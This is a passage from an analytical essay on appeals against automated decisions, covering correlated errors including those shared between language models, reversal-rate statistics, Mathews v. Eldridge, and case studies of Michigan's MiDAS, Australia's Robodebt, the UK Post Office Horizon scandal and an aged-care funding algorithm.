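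However, somebody has to act on that decision. If the agency pays only the people who win, 3,840 of the 6,000 errors remain after the appeals in the first arrangement. If it searches its records for everyone with a tax refund and corrects all their cases, the total number of remaining errors falls from 6,850 to 3,010. An agency can also quietly concede every such appeal and leave the fault in the program, so that only the people who appeal have their errors corrected.

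Correlated errors are in one way an advantage of automation, because they are easier to fix. Careless clerks make many different mistakes and retraining them all is slow, while a programmer can repair a faulty line of code in an afternoon. But someone has to find the fault first, and a ban on appeals removes one of the most likely ways to find it. Claimants might still complain to a newspaper or a legislator, and an auditor might notice the pattern. Otherwise the program will keep treating tax refunds as wages, and the agency's records will show no reversals.

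Individual appeals can reveal patterns in a social media platform's decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions in the European Union, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it disagreed with the platform in 70% of the cases it reviewed where users had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up. The figure was 65% for posts that platforms had removed under their rules on restricted goods and services. These figures cover only decisions that people disputed, so they don't measure how often platforms err in general, but they can help platforms decide which policies to examine first.

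### Machines that review machines

If rerunning the same program is useless, an agency might ask a different one to review the first. This would cost very little, but recent research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, suggests that models from different companies are much less independent than they look.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that models gave to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models the rate was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate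 models, even when their companies and designs differed. An agency that replaces both its models with better ones may therefore get fewer errors, but the two models may share a larger proportion of them.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasts by each of three models and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a task closer to adjudication. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If fifteen voters were each right only 75% of the time but made independent errors, their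 majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, using one model's answers to mark another's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they had also given. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked down right answers to questions they had got wrong. A model reviewing an appeal could likewise uphold a mistake that it would have made itself.

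Suppose that, in the worked example, a second model replaces the separate reviewer. It is also right on 90% of all 100,000 cases, but it misses half of the first program's errors, so it must be right on about 94% of the cases the first program got right. On the same 8,500 appeals, it corrects 2,000 errors and creates 250, which leaves 8,250 errors among the 100,000 cases instead of 6,850. The appeals now remove a net 1,750 errors instead of 3,150, although the second model is as accurate overall as the separate reviewer.

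These studies used exam questions and forecasts, not benefit claims. For a yes-or-no ruling, the relevant measure is how often both models err on the same case. People share blind spots too, especially if they trained from the same manual. Still, the research is a good reason to test a proposed reviewer, before relying on it, for how often it repeats the first model's mistakes. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question from a member of the European Parliament, cites an EU rule that already bars platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

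A second model is more useful if it has different evidence from the first. Ten excellent models that all read £1,450 in Pell's record would refuse her, while a simple program that compared the record with her payslip would find the mistake.

Applying to another firm may not make up for the lack of an appeal, because different firms' software can reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and up to twenty firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If all twenty firms had chosen at random, fewer than one applicant in 300 would have got no interviews. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none.

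### What reversal rates reveal

In the first arrangement of the worked example, the reviewer reverses 4,050 of 8,500 appealed decisions, or 48%. Using that figure as the program's error rate would overstate the rate almost fivefold, since only 10% of the program's decisions are wrong. The people who appeal are not typical of everyone the program refused, which is why appeals work and why their results are a poor measure of the whole system.

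The same problem affects the figures for Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare coverage. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least partly. The figures include refusals by staff as well as any by software.

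Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed about 9% of all their refusals. Nobody appealed 88.5% of the refusals, so the share that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to about 98%, if all of them were wrong. The true figure is presumably somewhere between, but we can't calculate it from the reversal rate alone.

Even the 9% may not all be errors. KFF points out that some first requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. An insurer that refused an incomplete request and later approved a complete one may have been right both times, though the patient still waited. The rates also varied widely between companies. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, patients appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of the appeals. CVS Health had the highest share of refusals appealed, 19.9%, and Centene had the highest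 share of appeals that succeeded, 95.5%. In the government's own Medicare programme in 2022, the latest year with comparable data, reviewers overturned only 28.7% of appealed refusals.

Social media platforms in Europe make far more decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law, users can complain to the platform and also take a dispute to an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds a reversal rate of 39%. That tally was published on a personal website and depends on what the platforms chose to count.

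Independent bodies disagree with platforms more often. From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the nearly 3,000 decisions for which it could examine the content. In another 7,378 cases, the platform sent nothing and the centre decided for the user by default. Including those cases would raise the rate to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform didn't respond. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found for users in 84.4% of its completed cases and in 72.1% of those where it examined the legal merits.

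Calculating an error rate from any of these figures would require knowing how many decisions were made and how many of the unchallenged ones were wrong. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms reported to an EU database for the second half of 2025, and found the data inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram, for instance, declared heavy use of full automation in their own reports but listed no fully automated decisions in the database. An outsider therefore can't work out how often users challenge a machine's decision and win.

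Reversals do have one rigorous use, which is to establish a minimum number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) show in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that this minimum holds however unrepresentative the appellants are. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on the original evidence, it has conceded an error rate of at least 4.7%. If it had promised a rate of no more than 3%, it broke that promise, unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken. All three work for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and their paper is purely theoretical.

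The method can prove that a system's error rate is higher than its operators claim, but never that the rate is low. In the worked example, the 3,600 genuine corrections prove an error rate of at least 3.6%. When people get no reasons, the provable minimum falls to 0.45%, although the program makes just as many errors. The minimum falls to zero if the reviewer repeats all of the program's mistakes, or if nobody may appeal. The method also requires the reviewer to apply the same standard to the same evidence, so Medicare refusals that insurers reversed after receiving new documents wouldn't count.

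### What appeals cost, and the *Eldridge* test

The most obvious drawback of an appeal is delay. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which is a long time for a post about a recent election. Appeals also use money that an agency could spend on benefits. If each review in the worked example costs £100, the 8,500 appeals cost £850,000, or about £270 for each net error removed. Without reasons, the agency would spend £500,000 with no net reduction in errors.

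Some groups also appeal more than others. Suppose the 10,000 wrong decisions are split equally between two towns. In one, 60% of the people affected appeal, perhaps because there is a free advice centre, and in the other only 20% do. The overall rate is still 40% and the reviewer still corrects 3,600 errors, but 2,700 of those corrections go to the first town and 900 to the second. After appeals, 2,300 people in the first town and 4,100 in the second still have a wrong decision, even though the system made the same number of errors in each.

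A successful appeal may achieve nothing. The EU's dispute bodies can't bind the platforms, so strictly speaking they don't hear appeals. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content in line with the conclusions of one such body, User Rights, in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

American courts weigh such costs with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. It told him of its tentative view, considered his written reply and ended his benefits. He could have had a hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court told courts to consider three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of any extra safeguard;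 and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard.

Eldridge lost. The Court accepted that the wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year and that the hardship might be significant. But he would receive back pay if he won, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. The Court thought medical reports were easier to assess on paper than the questions of credibility that often arise in welfare cases. It also expected almost everyone to ask for a hearing if payments continued in the meantime, and it noted the cost might fall on other, deserving claimants.

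Eldridge's supporters pointed out that officials reversed 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed further. The Court replied that the reversal rate for all denials of benefits was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding reversals at the reconsideration stage, which came fairly quickly. It added that claimants could submit new evidence at any time, so a reversal didn't necessarily mean that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. The Court's objection to the 58.6% figure was sound, but the lower rates can understate errors because they count every unchallenged denial as correct.

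Justice William Brennan dissented, calling it speculative to say that losing disability benefits would cause only limited hardship. He noted the hardship Eldridge had reportedly suffered, which back pay would not have undone. A lender had foreclosed on the family's home, and after their furniture was repossessed, Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

The three factors apply to a program as easily as to a state agency, though they have no set weights. For Pell's agency, a letter stating the recorded income and the limit would cost almost nothing and would help people recognise wrong decisions. A full hearing before every refusal would be much harder to justify when £90 a month is at stake. But *Eldridge* gives little support for abolishing appeals altogether. The dispute was about the timing of a hearing, and the Court relied on Eldridge's right to a hearing, and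 then to judicial review, before the denial of his claim became final.

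## Appeals that existed on paper: Michigan, Robodebt and the Post Office

George Eldridge lost his case partly because he could still get a full hearing later. Michigan's unemployment agency could have made a similar argument when it began using a program to accuse people of fraud in 2013. State law gave the accused five further steps for challenging the accusation, the last of them in court, but most people never took the first step.

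### Michigan's default finding of fraud

The program's name, MiDAS, is short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the pressures behind it. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's Auditor General also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

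Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants later sued officials and contractors over the program. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how MiDAS worked in a 2020 opinion, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, calling it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency had written. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, the program sent her a questionnaire. She had ten days to reply online or fourteen by post. The program could not determine whether she had meant to deceive anyone, but if she missed the deadline, it recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose.

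The agency's own arithmetic caused some of the mismatches. The same court's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), which summarises the claimants' allegations, describes a formula that averaged a person's wages over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight. The formula would show her earning $500 in each of the thirteen weeks, so she would appear to have hidden income in the eight weeks she claimed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one round of review to averaging, which the U.S. Department of Labor had by then disallowed.

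CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had recommended the averaging for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It also told the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and to offer fewer answers that led to findings of innocence. But CSG also wanted an examiner to review the program's recommendations and the questionnaire to make clear that a reply was required, both of which would have protected claimants. The agency's new form left out the two things that would have helped a claimant most, the facts behind the accusation and the warning that silence would count as fraud, although the old form had contained both.

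### From a notice to a seized tax refund

After finding fraud, the program sent the claimant two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a list of overpayments. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, depending on its size. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, published on FindLaw, lists the claimant's options. She could ask the agency for a new determination, appeal to an administrative law judge, ask that judge for a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. If she did nothing for thirty days, the finding became final. The notices did not mention that she could appeal late if she had good cause. The program then demanded payment and intercepted her tax refunds, and if these were not enough, the agency took money from her wages.

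According to the claimants' complaint, the program searched claims from the previous six years and sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. Someone who found work in 2011 would have had little reason to log in to an unemployment website two years later.

Kristen Mendyk had chosen to be contacted by mail, but the agency wrote to an old address. Between November 2013 and January 2014, it recorded three findings of fraud against her. Each is labelled "batch", meaning the program made the change automatically, and the final stages of each case took a few seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency demanded $32,748, including $22,702 in penalties, and collected nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. The agency wrote to her again when it reconsidered her case in 2016, but the post office returned that letter as undeliverable too.

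Mendyk admitted that she was responsible for keeping her address up to date and that she had reported the wrong wages, though she said she had done so by mistake. In 2017 she signed a consent judgment, admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. Almost two years after Cahoo's last benefit payment, the agency claimed $7,095 in overpaid benefits and a penalty of $28,380. But an examiner, not the program, had opened the fraud case, and Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading letters in her online account.

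Grant Bauserman, by contrast, met every deadline. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested through its website, which should have led to a hearing, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency. In June 2015, while the protest was still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing, and it returned the money.

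Other appellants faced a long wait in a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The claimants in *Cahoo* alleged that the agency left over 90% of calls about appeals unanswered. The collections department did take calls, but its head testified that she had no power to stop collection. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes in its 2021 ruling on the case that her staff told callers with questions about appeals to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

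### What a second look found

The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, said he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud but nobody acted on his advice. In September the U.S. Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and seen no such limit, but the department formally found a violation in November. A separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended with the state agreeing to suspend collection and review past findings.

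Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and had been wrong in 93% of those that officials had re-examined. The Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts as 20,965 of 22,427. The 93% figure covers only this first batch of re-examined cases, though Carr presents it as the error rate of the whole system.

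The state finished a wider review the next summer. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the original finding was made | Unappealed cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By the program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By the program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
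| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

Unlike the Medicare data, these figures measure how often unchallenged decisions were wrong. Officials reversed roughly 44,000 findings that no claimant had appealed. Another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. Even if claimants had won all of them, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

"Wrong" here means wrong about fraud. In most of the reversals, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They may still have owed the benefits, though not the penalty. On a bill like Cahoo's, with a fourfold penalty, removing the penalty would cut the debt by 80%. The table is also poor evidence of how much the investigators helped, because the program may have referred different kinds of cases to them.

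By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law prohibiting fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### Two lawsuits over the same appeals

Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in 2015 for taking their money without proper notice or a hearing. The agency replied that the unemployment statute already gave them remedies. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the agency, four to three. The majority held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. It found the ordinary appeals inadequate because the claimants wanted compensation for the way the agency had seized their property, not another ruling on their benefits. Justice David Viviano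 dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create such a claim.

The two sides announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and the Court of Claims gave it final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the agency first estimated that the automatic findings affected 40,000 people or more. But the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that claimants must act within six months of the first seizure of their money, which excluded anyone whose first loss came before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 applied. They recovered more than the agency had taken, and 969 also received hardship awards, averaging $4,131, for harms such as eviction and bankruptcy.

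At the final hearing, Nakeya Brown objected that she had received nothing. An administrative law judge had ruled that she left her job voluntarily, which she denied. Judge Douglas Shapiro sympathised but told her he had no authority to change that ruling.

*Cahoo* went less well for the claimants. In an early ruling, summarised in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let their main claim proceed. They alleged that the program had ended benefits immediately, and the court said that officials should have known to offer a hearing first. But by 2023 the evidence showed that all four remaining claimants had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and that it had sent each of them notices months or years before taking any money. The Sixth Circuit therefore gave two supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated clearly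 established law. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The four settled with the two remaining contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, though lawyers for both companies said their clients would have won at trial.

The 2023 ruling's reasoning is partly persuasive. A state can't make people open their mail, and an agency that could never treat silence as an answer would find it hard to close a case. But the agency in this case could have treated silence as a reason to recover the overpayment without also treating it as proof of intent. People left about 93% of fraud findings unchallenged, and most of those findings turned out to be wrong, so carelessness about mail is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

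### Robodebt's averages

Australia's government made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. From 2015 its welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, the agency divided the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt. Australians called the scheme Robodebt.

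Suppose a student can receive A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$200 (these rates are invented). He earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. In the year's other 13 fortnights he earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives A$6,500 in total. His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. That income would have entitled him to only A$100 a fortnight, so the agency calculates that it overpaid him by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights when he claimed benefit, or A$5,200 in total, although he owes nothing. The debt would have been correct if he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, but the agency can't tell from the annual figure which happened.

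The agency left him to find the proof himself, in payslips or bank statements that might be several years old, and the employers who issued the payslips might have closed. Before the scheme began, officials had often asked employers for such records themselves, but this took time, and the government expected automation to save money.

Some people did appeal, and won. Terry Carney, a law professor, sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the agency's decisions with its own. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he ruled the scheme unlawful five times in 2017. He reasoned that an average did not prove what a person had earned in any particular fortnight, and that the government had to prove the debt.

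The rulings helped the people who had appealed and almost nobody else. They came from the tribunal's first tier, which held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not read or cite them. The rulings also did not bind other tribunal members. The government could have appealed to the second tier, which gave public reasons, and from there the dispute could have reached a court. The claimants had won, so only the government had a reason to appeal, but it risked losing the whole scheme and chose not to.

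The rulings did not circulate widely, even inside the government. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at the department responsible, admitted to a royal commission that she had never read the 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Carney learned in September 2017 that the government would not renew his position. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found too little evidence to infer that the loss of posts such as his was part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

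The scheme ended only after people sued in the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the agency cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato had learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund, and in November 2019 the government conceded in her case that averaging alone was not enough to establish it. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$750 million of that, which it agreed to refund, and it paid another A$112 million under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

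The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) has a section on the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme, including government lawyers, the tribunal and the ombudsman. In the *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australian ministers agreed that those checks should have ended the scheme long before the Federal Court did, and accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. The ministers had a political reason to agree, because their party had opposed the earlier government, but that hardly makes the finding less plausible.

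The commission had also kept one chapter secret because it recommended investigating particular people. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government has now released the chapter and that the investigations have ended. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the member of parliament Chaney argued that Australia still needed a law on how public servants use automated decisions, with mandatory safeguards and oversight.

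### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

Juries and magistrates, not software, convicted defendants in the British Post Office scandal, and other defendants pleaded guilty. But the main evidence was often a figure produced by Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to post offices from 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster, who ran it as a contractor, to make up the difference. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions in England and Wales, and between 1999 and 2015 it secured about 700 convictions for offences such as theft and false accounting. Other prosecutors brought the total across the United Kingdom to more than 900.

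Horizon's figures were hard to dispute because courts presumed that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section in 1997. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and courts went back to the older presumption.

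There were sensible reasons for the change. A prosecutor could hardly certify every computer in a large network, and the Law Commission thought that most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by wrong data. Without a presumption, a defendant could demand proof that an ordinary till or telephone log was reliable, even if he had no reason to doubt it.

In principle, the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and also that the computer was reliable if the defendant produced enough evidence of a fault. But a sub-postmaster who saw an unexplained shortfall usually had no other evidence. Fujitsu had the error logs and technical staff, and the Post Office controlled most of what the defence could learn. The presumption that the computer was reliable therefore worked much like Robodebt's demand for old payslips, except that here the records existed and the accuser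 had access to them.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did contest the figures. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might have caused the shortfall of more than £74,000, called an expert and repeatedly asked for more data. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison while she was pregnant.

The Post Office did not pass on warnings it had received. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it, wrote that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of, and that this put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. The people convicted in its prosecutions did not learn of this advice until 2020. Each had a right to appeal, but an appeal made after the normal time limit usually needs new evidence, which the Post Office held.

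A civil lawsuit against the Post Office by Alan Bates and 554 other claimants finally exposed the faults. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He found that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew.

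Hundreds of other people had not appealed, and some no longer trusted the courts enough to try. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed convictions by category. The Act covers people who worked in a post office that used Horizon and were convicted of certain offences, such as theft, fraud or false accounting, during a set period. They did not have to apply, or to prove that Horizon was at fault. Those whose convictions were quashed could accept £600,000 in compensation instead of having their claims assessed in detail.

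This was the kind of general correction that correlated errors need, but it had drawbacks. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people, and asked recipients of compensation to sign a statement that they were innocent. Some lawyers worried about Parliament overturning court decisions. The Act also excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, so someone whose appeal had failed could be worse off than someone who had never appealed.

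The Act did not change the presumption about computers. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to reform it. Reform is difficult because it has to protect defendants without bringing back the problems of section 69. The law could keep the presumption for simple devices but require a prosecutor who relies on a complex system to disclose its known faults. That would have helped Misra more than a general right to question Horizon, which she already had.

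### Where the challenges broke down

All three systems produced correlated errors and allowed people to challenge them, but the challenges failed at different steps.

| Step | Michigan | Robodebt | Post Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often went to unused accounts or old addresses | Reached many people, but some learned of the debt from a seized refund | Defendants knew the charges |
| Reasons | The questionnaire omitted the facts behind the accusation | Many people could not tell how the agency had calculated the debt | Defendants saw a shortfall but not its cause |
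| Burden of proof | Silence counted as intent to deceive | Recipients had to disprove an average | Defendants had to produce evidence of a fault |
| Spread to similar cases | Followed a lawsuit and federal pressure | Private rulings left the scheme running | The Post Office withheld what it knew |

Better notice would probably have helped most in Michigan. A plain letter that reached people and listed the weeks in dispute would have let many of them spot the averaging at once. It would not have been enough for Mendyk, who had moved. A rule that let the agency infer an overpayment from silence, but not intent, would have spared her the default finding and its penalty.

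In Australia, clearer letters might have led to more appeals and more victories like those before Carney, but the agency could still have gone on averaging everyone else's income. A rule could have required the government either to appeal publicly or to suspend its method whenever a tribunal held the method unlawful. One tribunal member can be wrong, so it would be unreasonable for every such ruling to bind a national scheme immediately. But an appeal in 2017 would have put the question to a higher tribunal more than two years before the government conceded that the method was unlawful.

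## Human override: who has it and whether it helps

In Michigan, a program could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. In Australia's aged care system, a trained assessor interviews the older person and a second official signs the result. But since 1 November 2025, neither has been able to change the level of home care funding that an algorithm assigns, even if both think it is wrong.

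### From an interview to a funding level

The money comes from a program called Support at Home, which pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and gardening. It has eight levels, with a larger budget at each higher level. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Sam Rae, the aged care minister, explained how people are assigned a level. An assessor talks to the person, usually at home and often with a relative or friend present, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, or IAT. Software then applies the government's Aged Care Rules to those answers, and a second person, the assessment delegate, signs off on the result.

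The algorithm has three layers, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first covers what the person can and cannot do, the second covers how far someone already meets the resulting needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complex. Suppose two women both need help to shower. One has a daughter who comes every morning to help, while the other lives alone and so has a larger unmet need. If the second woman is also losing her sight, the third layer might raise her level further.

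The Rules set out the first two layers but not the equations in the third, which are regressions, or formulas fitted to past data. The tool therefore combines fixed rules with a small amount of learning from data. Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that Rae told parliament the tool contains no artificial intelligence. Whether or not that is accurate, it does not affect who can change the result. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* explains that a separate algorithm determines how urgently each person needs help, and so how long they wait.

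### How assessors lost the override

Liao reports that early departmental guidance promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the launch. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the tool went live. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the finished system was a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

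The department told assessment organisations that the change was a clarification. In its talking points for the eve of the launch, it explained that an assessor who recommends ongoing home support must accept the level the system produces, because the Rules allow no other. The software still has an override function, but assessors may use it only to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term care, such as end-of-life support, and they must enter a reason. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

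The same papers include an answer for staff who asked how they could know the algorithm would be right without their clinical judgement. The answer cites the more than 22,000 assessments the department used to build it. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that had reviewed the data from that 2023 trial, was more cautious. Assessors had given some of the tests, including two for incontinence and one for depression, to fewer than 3% of participants, probably because few people met the criteria for them. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it affect anyone's funding. It was mainly considering an algorithm used alongside human assessments, and did not examine whether the algorithm was good enough to replace a human decision.

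### What was final, and for whom

Although the decision was final for the staff who made it, an older person who disagreed with her level could still challenge it. She or her registered supporter had 28 days to ask the department for a review, and a tribunal was available much later in the process.

Whether a review could help depended on the kind of mistake. If an assessor recorded that a man could shower alone when he couldn't, the department could correct the answer, and the algorithm might then give him a higher level. But if all his answers were accurate and his level was still too low for an unusual combination of illnesses, there was no answer to correct, and a reviewer who had to follow the same Rules would presumably reach the same level. The department's Secretary, whose legal title is System Governor, already had a power to override automated decisions, but this would help the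 man little if the Rules permitted only one result.

| Person | Power over a home care level, from November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Assessor | Chooses the answers that go into the tool, but not the level |
| Assessment delegate | Signs the result, and can request correction of an error within 42 days |
| Older person or supporter | Can ask the department for a review within 28 days |
| Department's reviewer | Can change a level that rests on wrong answers |

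David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a statement by an opposition member of parliament, reports that people made 989 requests for review in the tool's first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. The monthly rate rose about fourteenfold.

By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989. Liao reports that it affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures leave 65 cases unexplained. The department changed 59% of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or changed. This isn't the tool's error rate, for the reasons that apply to all reversal rates. Nor does it show how often a reviewer disagreed with the algorithm, since some of the changes may have come from correcting an assessor's answers. Some applicants may have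 withdrawn because they gave up, and others because a new assessment gave them what they wanted.

Rae found the figures more reassuring. He said that only half a percent of the 260,000 assessments completed between September and March had led to a request for review. But few of the people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud challenged the finding either, and an 85-year-old who has just received some help may be reluctant to complain that it is too little. The rate has also risen from less than 0.1% in 2024–25, when there were 170 requests. The department says it drew on more than 200,000 assessments from that year.

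### The Ombudsman's report

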